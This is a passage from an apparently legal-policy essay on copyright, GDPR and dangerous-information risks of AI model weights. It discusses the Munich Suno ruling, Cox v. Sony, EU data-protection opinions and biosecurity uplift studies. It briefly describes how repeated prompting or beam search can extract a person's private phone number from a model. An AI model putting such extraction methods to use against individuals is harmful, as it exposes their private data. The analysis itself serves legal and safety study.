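Several courts could reach the question, but most can avoid it. The OpenAI case in New York is at the summary judgment stage. In California, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic argues that its training was fair use and that users cause any outputs containing lyrics. The judge at first seemed open to the defence, suggesting that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue. Neither the GPT models in the New York case nor Claude was released as downloadable weights, so the courts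 may well concentrate on training and outputs.

An appeals court has ruled against Ross, a defunct startup that used material from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival research tool. The judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but lawyers expect plaintiffs to use the ruling's reasoning in such cases. In May 2026 a judge allowed three authors to proceed with claims that Nvidia had trained a language model on their books. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) covers the training data, not what remained in the weights.

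Apart from *Andersen*, the case most likely to produce a ruling on released weights may be EVOX Productions' suit over about 104,000 car photographs. EVOX is suing the image generator companies Stability AI and Runway, as well as the hosting platform Hugging Face. In October 2026, Stability, Runway and the art website DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the claims. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), they argue that the training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late, and that the outputs copy only a photographic "look". If the case against Hugging Face continues, the court may have to decide whether a company can infringe by hosting a model it did not train.

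## Showing outputs, hosting a model and releasing its weights

The argument's third premise is that whoever gives the public an object containing a work distributes the work. But copyright law has separate rights for copying a work, distributing copies, performing it and displaying it. A developer may do some of these things without the others, depending largely on how it offers the model. Suppose a music generator has memorized "Daddy Cool", as Suno's had according to the Munich court, and that its weights contain the song.

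### One song, three ways of offering it

Suno is an example of API display, because its users receive recordings but never the model. Its website runs on servers in the United States, and the model for its German users is on another company's servers in Germany. As Munich Regional Court I describes the service, each prompt produces two recordings within seconds. The server stores each recording while the model is still generating it, so that the user can start listening at once. Suno also stores the finished recording, the user's device holds a temporary copy in its memory, and the user can download an MP3 file. If one of the recordings is recognizably "Daddy Cool", a single prompt can lead to four copies of the song, besides the one in the weights.

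Under hosted inference, the operator copies the song when it installs the weights on its own servers, before any customer sends a prompt. The operator's machines then generate the recordings the same way Suno's do. The developer makes none of these copies and may not know that the operator exists.

In an open-weight release, the developer uploads the weights to a platform such as Hugging Face, which stores them and sends them to anyone who requests them. Every download creates another copy. The public receives the song only in encoded form and can't listen to it until somebody runs the model with a suitable prompt. Most downloaders will never do that. Anyone who does will produce the recording on their own computer, where the developer can't see or stop it.

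### Distribution, performance and display in the United States

The US Copyright Act gives the owner of a song separate exclusive rights to reproduce it, adapt it, distribute copies to the public, perform it publicly and display it publicly. Congress wrote the distribution right with sales, rentals and loans of physical copies in mind, but American courts also apply it to downloads, which leave the sender's file in place and create a new one for the recipient. The right covers only copies, so when people download a model, whether its developer has distributed "Daddy Cool" depends on whether the weights are a copy of the song.

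American courts disagree about whether offering a file counts as distributing it when nobody can prove a download. In *Hotaling v. Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints* (1997), an appeals court held that a library distributes a work by listing it in the catalogue and letting the public use it. In *Capitol Records v. Thomas* (2008), a judge ordered a new trial for a woman who had shared songs online, because he had wrongly told the jury that making them available counted as distribution. The disagreement hardly matters for a popular model, since platforms publish download counts. It could matter for an altered version that nobody seems to have downloaded.

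Releasing weights is not a public performance. In *United States v. ASCAP* (2010), an appeals court held that downloading a song doesn't publicly perform it, because nobody hears the music during the transfer. Nobody hears music while a weights file downloads either, and even afterwards a user has to generate something with the model before hearing anything.

When a company offers a model through an API, streaming a generated song to a user performs it, and showing lyrics on a screen displays them, but nobody outside the company gets a copy of the weights. Whether such a performance is public is less clear when each recording goes to one person. In *Cartoon Network*, the appeals court thought that playing a subscriber's own recording back to that subscriber was not a public performance. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), however, the Supreme Court held that a company streaming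 broadcast television performed it publicly, even though it made a separate copy for each viewer. A music generator also makes a new recording for each user, so the company could cite *Cartoon Network* and the copyright holder could cite *Aereo*.

### Why a download is not distribution in the EU

In EU law, by contrast, the distribution right covers physical objects such as books and records, and online access falls under communication to the public. The leading case is *Tom Kabinet* (2019), about a Dutch company that sold second-hand e-books as downloads. For a printed book, the distribution right in a particular copy ends once the rightsholder has sold it, which is why second-hand bookshops are legal. The company wanted the same rule for e-books. The EU's Court of Justice held that supplying an e-book for download, for permanent use, is communication to the public, and that the right to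 control this does not end with the first sale.

A developer would therefore be distributing its model in the EU sense if it mailed customers hard drives containing it, but not if it uploaded the same file. Read literally, the third premise is false in the EU for almost every open-weight release. Developers gain little from this, because communication to the public also requires the rightsholder's permission. That right is broader than distribution in one respect, since it applies even if nobody downloads anything.

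The table shows the results for "Daddy Cool", on the assumption that the weights contain it and before any exception or fair use defence.

| | API display | Hosted inference | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | The developer's own or rented servers | The operator's servers as well | The hosting platform and every downloader's computer as well |
| Who copies the weights | The developer | The operator | The developer, the platform and each downloader |
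| Where recordings of the song arise | The developer's servers and users' devices | The operator's servers and users' devices | Wherever a downloader generates one |
| What the public receives | Recordings | Recordings | The weights |
| Rights engaged in the US | Reproduction; performance, if public; distribution of downloaded recordings | The same, mainly by the operator | Reproduction and distribution |
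| Rights engaged in the EU | Reproduction and communication to the public | The same, mainly by the operator | Reproduction; probably communication to the public |

### Suno's second infringement

The last entry in the table is "probably" because no court has ruled on it. The closest authority is the second half of the Suno judgment. After finding copies of the six songs in the model, Munich Regional Court I held that Suno also infringed the right of communication to the public merely by offering the model, even before any output exists. This went further than *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), which had argued that outputs may trigger this right, especially when they reach people through public interfaces.

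It began with the act of communication. EU case law defines this broadly and without regard to the technology, so in the court's view it includes models. A communication takes place as soon as people have access to the work, whether or not anyone uses it. The court took this from the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996, which the EU directive implements and which refers to offering a work for retrieval, not to the retrieval itself. Suno had therefore communicated the songs from the moment it switched on online access for its users. (The judges cited *Tom Kabinet* here, but only on the need to read the directive in line with the treaty.)

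The court then held that Suno did this directly, not as a mere intermediary. Suno had chosen the training data, designed the model and trained it. Simple prompts that specified no melody were enough to retrieve the songs, so Suno, not the user, had determined the musical content. That distinguished Suno from a hosting platform or a supplier of equipment.

Suno objected that EU law also requires a central role and deliberate conduct. The court thought these criteria applied only to indirect communication, but found that Suno met them anyway. Its role was central because nobody could have heard the songs through the service if the model had not memorized them. For its conduct to be deliberate, Suno didn't need to know which songs were in the model. Specialists had known about memorization at least since a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues, and YouTube videos explained step by step how to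 make cover versions with Suno. The court also pointed out that Suno had bypassed YouTube's copy protection to get the recordings and ran the service for profit.

Finally, the songs had to reach a public. Anyone with an internet connection could register for free, and the service had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024. This was also a new public, because a composer's permission to use a song on one website does not cover every other site, let alone a model.

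When the court turned to the recordings themselves, the number of attempts again didn't help Suno. The court said that the public had access even if only every fourth or every 176th prompt produced something close to the original. One success in 176 prompts would be a nuisance for a single user but not a serious barrier. A free account allows ten recordings a day, or five prompts, so 176 prompts would take 36 days. With the $10 subscription, which includes 500 recordings a month, they would use about $7 worth. Someone running downloaded weights would have no daily limit.

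### Would a bare file count?

Suno hosted its model rather than releasing it, so the court did not have to consider weights released without an interface. Much of its reasoning would also apply to them. If giving the public access to a song is enough to communicate it, a public download link does so before anyone downloads the file. Posting an MP3 file likewise communicates the song, even though the file is silent without a player. The developer of an open-weight model also chose the training data, as Suno did. The court's order covers communicating the songs by offering such a model or through an application that uses one.

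On the other side, the order refers to versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno, which the public could use only through Suno's service. The judges repeatedly mentioned the user interface and described Suno as the provider of both the model and the interface. Someone who downloads only the weights has to supply the software, the hardware and the prompt. Under EU law, merely providing physical facilities for a communication is also not itself a communication. But this last point is weak if the weights contain the song, because the developer is then supplying the song as well as a means of playing it.

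A better argument against extending the ruling is the court's remark that a work might not be publicly accessible if it is hard to perceive. A work is communicated to the public only if a considerable number of people can access it. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, too much for most home computers, and many people wouldn't know how to run it.

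Those obstacles are smaller than they look. People can rent a suitable computer by the hour, and smaller models run on an ordinary laptop with free software. Nor does "a considerable number" mean everybody. Many people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B, and anyone able to run it can get nearly all of *Harry Potter* out of it, so it would be strange to call that book inaccessible to the public. The ruling therefore probably extends to a released file for works that people can easily extract, but probably not for the rest, such as the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that nobody could get out by repeated prompting. This is close to Lemley and Cooper's test, but their test uses ease of extraction to decide whether the model contains a copy, while under the Munich ruling it would decide whether the developer has communicated the work.

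### Only the download enters Britain

Location matters more under British law. Getty's remaining claim against Stability AI concerns importing an infringing copy or dealing in one. Popple and Acton, of the law firm Taylor Wessing, point out that Stable Diffusion's weights enter the United Kingdom only in the downloadable version. The web version runs on servers abroad and sends British users only pictures. They presume that the web version would not infringe even if Getty wins its appeal. If so, Stability could get around the ruling by withdrawing the download in Britain and keeping the website.

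For this claim, releasing the weights is riskier than hosting the model, whatever the outputs look like. Popple and Acton caution that Getty may still find an argument against the web version, and that Stability may ask the appeal judges to reconsider whether an intangible model can be an "article". If it can't, the import rules would not apply to downloaded weights, and rightsholders would have to rely on the ordinary right against copying. Downloaders would still face a problem under that right, because they make their copies in Britain.

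Suno could presumably end one of its infringements in Germany in the same way, by moving the model to servers elsewhere, which would remove the copy in the weights from Germany. This might not end the communication to the public, because people in Germany could still use the service, although the court mentioned the German servers when it explained why Suno had infringed that right. A developer that has released its weights does not have this option, because it cannot control where downloaders keep their copies.

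### Output filters as a defence

A developer that keeps its weights can also try to prevent infringing outputs, which may reduce its liability under European law. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, Advocate General Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible for infringing answers if the infringements are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. He also thinks that a chatbot generally makes an article available to the public only if its answers systematically reproduce the article's form of expression in a recognizable way. An effective filter would therefore help the provider by making such answers rare and by showing that it had taken precautions.

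His opinion concerns articles that Gemini looks up on the web. If judges apply the same approach to memorized works, a filter that reliably blocks "Daddy Cool" should protect a company like Suno against a claim over outputs. The filter should also protect the company against a claim that it communicated the song, because the public would no longer have access to it. But the filter would be no defence to the claim over the copy in the weights. GEMA made the same point about Suno's safeguards, which it said were not yet in place when it sued. American courts may also take filters into account, as Alsup did in *Bartz*.

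Once the weights are public, only whoever runs the model can use this defence. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies choosing between open and closed models that a closed provider can update its filters centrally, while a company running an open-weight model starts with whatever filters came with it. The company may lose the protection of those filters, even unintentionally, by fine-tuning the model or altering the filters. Many closed providers also promise to cover customers who are sued over an output, usually only if they left the built-in filters on. Common open-weight licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, disclaim all liability, which shifts much of the risk from the developer to the companies that use the model.

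### Copies that nobody can recall

A court order against a developer is less effective once the model's weights are public. In the Suno case, Munich Regional Court I ordered the company to stop storing the six songs in its models in Germany, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Suno can comply by deleting the models, replacing them or moving them out of the country. A court could also order the developer of an open-weight model to take down its file, but the claimant would still have to find everyone who already has a copy and sue each of them wherever they live.

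Suno must also tell GEMA how often it infringed and what it earned from the infringement, so that GEMA can work out its damages. Suno can consult its server records. The developer of a released model could report the number of downloads from its own page, but not how many people then generated "Daddy Cool".

The copies also differ from one another. Downloaders fine-tune models, merge them with others and round the weights to fewer bits so that they run on cheaper hardware, and many upload the results for others to download. Rounding changes nearly every number in the file but often has little effect on the model's output, so a memorized song may well remain in the model. The effect of fine-tuning is harder to predict. A claimant would have to test each version separately. If a version still contains the song, the person who uploaded it has distributed the song in the American sense, regardless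 of what the original developer has done since.

### Hosting platforms, operators and downloaders

Hosting platforms have the best protection. Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act shields services that store information for their users if they don't know the information is illegal, or act quickly once they find out. Suno relied on this rule and lost, because the court regarded the model and the recordings as Suno's own content. Hugging Face is in a better position when a developer uploads a model, because Hugging Face neither trained the model nor chose the songs. American law has a similar rule for platforms that remove infringing material after a complaint. A complaint that a model contains a particular song would be harder to check than most, because the platform would have to run the model to find out.

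An operator of hosted inference would struggle to rely on that protection, because its customers supply prompts, not the model. The operator usually picks the model, installs it and sells the outputs. It could argue that it didn't train the model, since the court held Suno responsible largely because Suno had trained its own. That argument might work against a claim over individual recordings, but it would be less convincing for the copy in the weights. German law treats the person who technically brings a copy about as its maker, and the operator has installed the file on its own servers.

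Downloaders are the least likely to realize that they have copied anything. In the United States, direct infringement doesn't require knowledge, so a company that downloads a model to summarize invoices could be liable for copying every work the model has memorized. Fair use may well excuse it, since the company has no interest in those works. If it doesn't, a court can reduce the statutory damages for an innocent infringer to as little as $200 per work, which still adds up for a model that contains thousands of works. British import liability applies only to someone who knew or had reason to believe that the article was an infringing copy, and it exempts imports for private and domestic use. A business that had read about the Munich rulings might find it harder to plead ignorance.

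### If the weights are not copies

If a court instead rejects the second premise and holds that weights contain no works, releasing them distributes none, and the first copy of "Daddy Cool" is made when someone generates it. That person may be liable for the recording. The developer could be liable only for its part in another person's infringement, and the US Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (25 March 2026) made such claims much harder to win.

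Sony and other record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider with millions of subscribers, over its subscribers' music piracy. The court had to decide whether Cox was liable merely because it kept serving subscribers associated with infringement notices (Schmitz 2026, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al*). The lower courts had exposed Cox to nearly $1 billion in damages, according to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*. The firm also expects consequences for generative AI services.

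All nine justices sided with Cox. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the new rule that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". The copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to it. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* explains that Cox had done neither and that internet access has substantial lawful uses.

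A general-purpose model also has many lawful uses. Under this rule, its developer would probably not be liable for downloaders who extract songs, even if it knew that some of them would. The result could be different for a developer that advertised its model as a way to get free copies of hit songs, or for someone who fine-tuned a model to recite novels and released it for that purpose.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the outcome but not with the rule. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that she wanted to keep the older test, which asks whether the defendant materially contributed to the infringement. The other seven justices rejected that test, which would be riskier for a developer that kept offering a model after learning that people were using it to copy a particular book.

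American law also recognizes vicarious liability, which applies to someone who can control the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. An employer or the owner of a market hall may meet both conditions. The developer of a released model usually doesn't, because it can't control what downloaders do and earns nothing from it. But a company that sells access through an API can block prompts and close accounts, and it charges for the service.

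Such a company may also be directly liable, because its own servers make the recording. It could argue that the user makes the copy by entering the prompt. The court in *Cartoon Network* accepted a similar argument and treated customers as the makers of the television recordings they had ordered. Munich Regional Court I rejected a comparison between Suno's model and internet radio recorders, whose users German courts also regard as the makers of the copies. Suno's model had supplied the melody itself, whereas a recorder copies whatever the user selects.

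In the United States, whether releasing weights is legally riskier than offering an API can therefore depend on whether the weights count as copies. If they do, release is riskier, because the developer also distributes the copies and gives up control over the outputs. If they don't, release may be safer, because other people make the outputs and *Cox* largely protects the developer from liability for what those people do.

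## Personal data held in a model

Lemley and Cooper want copyright judges to ask how much effort it takes to extract a work from a model. EU data protection law already has a similar test. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information, and whether information counts as anonymous depends partly on how hard it would be to identify the person it concerns.

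### The GDPR's test

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation that holds the data or by anybody else, taking into account cost, time and the available technology. The EU's Court of Justice disregards means that are illegal or take disproportionate effort. A library card number, for example, is personal data for anyone who can look it up in the library's database.

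The definition of personal data covers much more than verbatim text. Copyright protects an author's wording, while data protection law protects people against misuse of the information itself. If a model has learned from a dozen news reports that a certain man was once arrested, it may hold personal data about him even if it can't repeat a sentence from any of them. Information can be personal data even if it is wrong. Word-for-word extraction is therefore a poor measure of how much personal data a model holds.

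### Hamburg's view that models store no personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. A model receives the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied) as tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these tokens is about anybody, and the "ogen" in "gelogen" also occurs in "personenbezogen", the German for "personal". The weights record only that "ller" is a likelier continuation of "Mü" than, say, "he". Earlier Court of Justice cases dealt with identifiers such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, whose function is to point to a particular person or object. The authority thinks tokens and the relationships between them have no such function.

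This argument would also apply to an ordinary spreadsheet, which stores a phone number as digits that occur in millions of other numbers. The information is in the order of the digits, which a model can memorize too. The authority also rejects a comparison with encryption because no key can restore the complete training data. That is true, but being unable to recover the rest of the data does little to protect a person whose address is in the model.

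The paper's better argument is that extracting data takes effort. Extraction requires expertise and time, an attacker needs the training data to tell real information from invented, and bypassing a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. This argument is more convincing for ChatGPT than for downloaded weights, which people can run without a filter and as often as they like.

If Hamburg's data protection authority is right, releasing weights discloses no personal data. A company could then store a model on its server without any duties under the GDPR, even if the developer trained it illegally. The GDPR would apply only when someone uses the model in a system that processes personal data, for instance in its outputs.

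### The European Board and access to the model

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, came to a different conclusion five months later. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and information can relate to a person even in encoded form. Some models always contain personal data, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. For most others, the authorities have to decide case by case.

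A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone will extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The Board calls for an "insignificant" likelihood for each of those people but doesn't give a number.

Whether a model is anonymous can depend on who has access to it. The Board contrasts a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods, with an internal one that only employees can use. The same weights could therefore be anonymous inside a company but not on Hugging Face. An API falls in between because many people can send prompts, but the developer can limit and filter what they get. Offering only an API doesn't automatically make the model anonymous, since the authorities must also consider direct access to the weights and unintended disclosure. A developer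 relying on its API for anonymity would have to protect the weights well against theft.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, distinguishes between a model and the system built on it. Under its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the use of a system can fall outside the GDPR even if the model contains personal data. This requires that users have no way of reaching or recovering the model, and that attack tests show users are very unlikely to extract personal data through the system. Contracts that forbid extraction are not enough. A developer that publishes the weights can't meet the first condition.

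### One phone number, 10,000 attempts

Suppose a web page, since deleted, gave a woman's private phone number. A model trained on that page produces the number once in 10,000 attempts when someone enters her name and town. The chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

which is 63% for 10,000 attempts and 95% for about 30,000. The Hamburg paper mentions an attack in which 25 million queries cost $200. At that price, 30,000 attempts would cost 24 cents. The authority objects that the $200 doesn't include the expertise, the working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of training data.

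Someone looking for one woman's phone number doesn't need the training data to recognize it. In 100,000 attempts, her number would appear about ten times, while a number the model made up at random would probably appear once or not at all. The attacker could call the few numbers that repeat. With the weights, beam search may find her number on the first attempt.

The prompt matters more than the number of attempts. If the model outputs a person's phone number only after the exact sentences that preceded it on the web page, most people who can write the prompt already have the phone number. The law firm blog VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* compares the prompt to a key and considers, for each application, whether anyone is reasonably likely to use it. Any stalker would know the person's name and town, so someone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that needs only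 those.

The table applies each view to this example.

| | API display | Hosted inference | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg DPA | No personal data in the weights; the developer is responsible for outputs | No personal data in the weights; the operator is responsible for outputs | No personal data in the weights; whoever runs the model is responsible for outputs |
| EDPB | Anonymous only if the filters work and the weights are secure | The same, but the operator's own access to the weights also counts | Almost certainly not anonymous |
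| CNIL | The model is not anonymous, but using the service may fall outside the GDPR | The same for the operator's service; the GDPR covers supplying the weights to the operator | The GDPR covers the model and its release |
| VISCHER | Depends on whether users are likely to enter such a prompt | Depends on the operator's customers | Depends on each downloader's use |

A filter that blocks everything resembling a phone number could make a big difference in the first two columns. But it would not make a general-purpose chatbot anonymous, because the chatbot also answers questions about politicians and celebrities. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) says that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data for this reason. So the difference between an API and a release is most likely to affect whether the GDPR applies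 when a model is specialised, such as one a hospital has trained to draft medical reports. For a model like Llama, the GDPR would probably apply even without the phone number, though the number affects how serious the risk is.

### A legal basis for release and duties for downloaders

The GDPR's definition of processing includes making data available, so a developer that publishes personal data in weights needs a legal basis. It can't ask millions of people for consent. The usual alternative is legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful and real, the developer must need to process the data to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

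According to LexBlog, the CNIL recognizes that releasing a model openly lets outsiders examine and discuss it, but sees a higher risk of misuse. The CNIL recommends security measures, enough transparency, ways for people to exercise their rights, and legal measures such as licences that restrict reuse. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences contain no such restriction.

Legitimate interest is also not enough to justify processing sensitive data, such as information about someone's health. Article 9 prohibits such processing unless a specific exception applies. The Board left this prohibition out of its analysis, although training data drawn from much of the web almost certainly includes posts about people's illnesses.

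If the weights contain personal data, the CNIL applies the GDPR to everyone who handles them. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household use, but a company that downloads a model to summarize invoices becomes responsible for the personal data in its copy. The European Data Protection Board expects such a company to check where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has found that the developer broke the law. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk. Filters count in the company's favour if the company can't bypass them.

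Because extraction methods improve, the CNIL advises developers to repeat their analysis regularly. If someone extracts personal data, the developer must consider whether this is a data breach, which it may have to report within 72 hours. The developer isn't necessarily at fault if its original analysis was careful and nobody could have foreseen the new method, but the authority can still require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

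### Erasure requests after release

Under Article 17, the woman in the example may ask the developer to erase her number, but the developer first has to find it. The CNIL accepts that developers often can't identify a particular person's data in a model, but says they should then let the person help, for instance by sending the prompts that produce the data. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) warn that companies could use this difficulty as a loophole to refuse requests.

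Once the developer has found the number, the CNIL weighs the harm to her against the cost of removing it. In one of its examples, a developer may generally refuse to retrain a large language model because a public figure wants their data removed. In another, an insurance model reveals how much a customer received for a claim, and the developer must generally offer a solution. A private phone number seems closer to the insurance case, though retraining a large language model costs far more than retraining an insurance model.

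Retraining without the data is the most effective remedy. A developer can collect requests and deal with them together, but it must respond to each within three months. If retraining is disproportionate, the CNIL recommends a filter, provided that users can't circumvent it. A filter can meet that condition on an API but not on released weights, so the developer of an open model may have to choose between a very expensive remedy and none. Grasshoff and colleagues report that some lawyers go further than the CNIL and argue that Article 17 entitles people to full retraining.

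Researchers are also developing "unlearning" methods, which try to remove particular data from a finished model with less computation than retraining. These methods can leave traces of the data. They also create a new risk, because someone who compares the model before and after may be able to work out what the developer removed. This comparison is easy with an open-weight model because the old version remains in circulation.

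Neither retraining nor unlearning changes copies that people have already downloaded. When an organisation must erase personal data it has made public, Article 17(2) of the GDPR requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing the data. Article 19 requires organisations to tell each recipient of the data about an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL suggests that developers require users by contract to use only an updated version, and encourage holders of earlier versions to delete or replace them. A developer that doesn't know who has a copy can do little more than post a notice.

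### Tracing a model's descendants

The number may also be in models that other people have made from the original. Grasshoff and colleagues call these "models in the dark", because participants in the supply chain usually know only their immediate neighbours. The woman may find her number in a chatbot without knowing which model it came from, and the company that runs the chatbot may not know either.

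The CNIL has built a tool called Genmod to trace which models were made from which others. Berkouk and Charles (2025), in *Open source AI project*, explain that if a model has learned personal data, a second model made from it is likely to contain the data too, and so is a third made from the second. The CNIL's notice for the tool, *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte*, lists fine-tuned, rounded and merged models as descendants, along with versions adapted to run with little computing power. By September 2025, Hugging Face offered two million models.

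The CNIL released Genmod in November 2025. The CNIL's *AI* (2026), an announcement from August, says that a new version updates its data weekly from Hugging Face and can complete a search of unlimited depth in about twenty seconds. A search can show which models may have inherited the phone number, but someone still has to test them. It doesn't show copies on private computers.

### What the EU's reform would change

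The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package of late 2025 included a proposal to change the GDPR so that information would be personal data only for organisations that can realistically identify the person. A model could then be personal data for its developer but perhaps not for a small firm that uses it to summarize invoices. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reports that the proposal followed recent Court of Justice rulings on data whose holder can't identify the people it concerns, and that it failed after the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor objected. Companies can still rely on those rulings, which remain in force.

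The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data. A Council of the EU working paper describes a new Article 29a that would move the "means reasonably likely to be used" test from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding text. The Board would have to give an opinion on how to apply it.

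A Council draft from May deleted the Commission's clause on legitimate interest for AI, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), but the Council's October text includes a version of it. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and says companies could use almost any personal data as long as they used it in the context of AI. The text mentions the existing right to object, but noyb dismisses the mention because the right would apply anyway.

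If the clause becomes law, developers will find it easier to justify training a model and perhaps releasing its weights. It would not make the weights anonymous or remove the right to erasure. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, and the present GDPR applies until they agree.

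## Dangerous and illegal information in released weights

Information can be harmful even when a model doesn't reproduce its original wording. A stalker can use a phone number whatever sentence it appeared in, and someone who wants to make a weapon can follow paraphrased instructions. But a model can also give people dangerous information that nobody has written down. If most of the danger comes from that kind of information, it matters less whether releasing the weights also publishes the training data.

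### Copying, recall and explanation

Suppose someone asks a released model for help with a weapon. The model might reproduce a manual from its training data. It might combine memorized facts from hundreds of papers and websites in new wording. Or it might generate an explanation that was in no training document, such as why this person's experiment keeps failing and what to change.

Only the recitation is memorized in the sense that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized *Harry Potter*. Extraction tests don't detect recalled facts, because there is no particular passage for the output to match. An explanation of a new problem isn't in the training data, so a developer who releases the weights has distributed a means of producing the explanation rather than a copy of it.

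Recitation is probably also the least dangerous of these. Models mostly memorize text that occurs many times in their training data, so a manual that a model can recite is usually already on many websites. The main exception would be a document that was widely available during training and has since disappeared, like the deleted web page with the phone number.

Governments worried about dangerous explanations long before language models existed. In 1979 the United States persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Howard Morland, the author, had worked out the design from unclassified sources and interviews, without copying any secret document, but the government still considered the result secret. It dropped the case after other people published similar information.

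There is good evidence that language models can do more than recite. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before the company released it. In one test, biologists with PhDs wrote down laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, then described what happens when someone gets a step wrong. The model had to find the mistake, and it could not have copied the answer because there was no source to copy from. It did significantly better than competing open-weight models, though it remained worse than experts at debugging procedures.

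By late 2026, open-weight models outscored experts on several written tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 such models, including the company's own Beam.

| Subject of the test | Beam | Best of the 13 models | Expert reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% |
| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% |
| Laboratory work in virology | 52.0% | 56.4% | 21.1% |
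| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61.0% | 61.0% | 31% |

All but the advanced problems are lists of four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Even with four statements, a random guess would be right at most about once in 15 attempts. On the pathogen test, the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%. These scores show that the models contain a lot of knowledge, but not that they could help someone carry out an experiment.

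### What an explanation is worth in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the developers' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

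Both groups could read what was published online, so the trial compares published information with the same information plus a model to explain it. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so AI made no significant difference on the main measure. It may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

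This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants' reports suggest that handling cells was part of the difficulty. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because video shows this better than text does. The models also often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong.

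The effect was much larger on tasks that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The experts could look up anything but could not use AI or ask colleagues, so access to published information can't account for the novices' lead. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting as much help from the models as they could have.

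That study had only 57 participants, who knew whether they had access to AI. Still, the two results are consistent if AI supplies most of the knowledge a novice lacks but little of the manual skill. Both studies used models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. They can't show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help, or what will happen when more laboratory work is automated.

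### Training a released model to be dangerous

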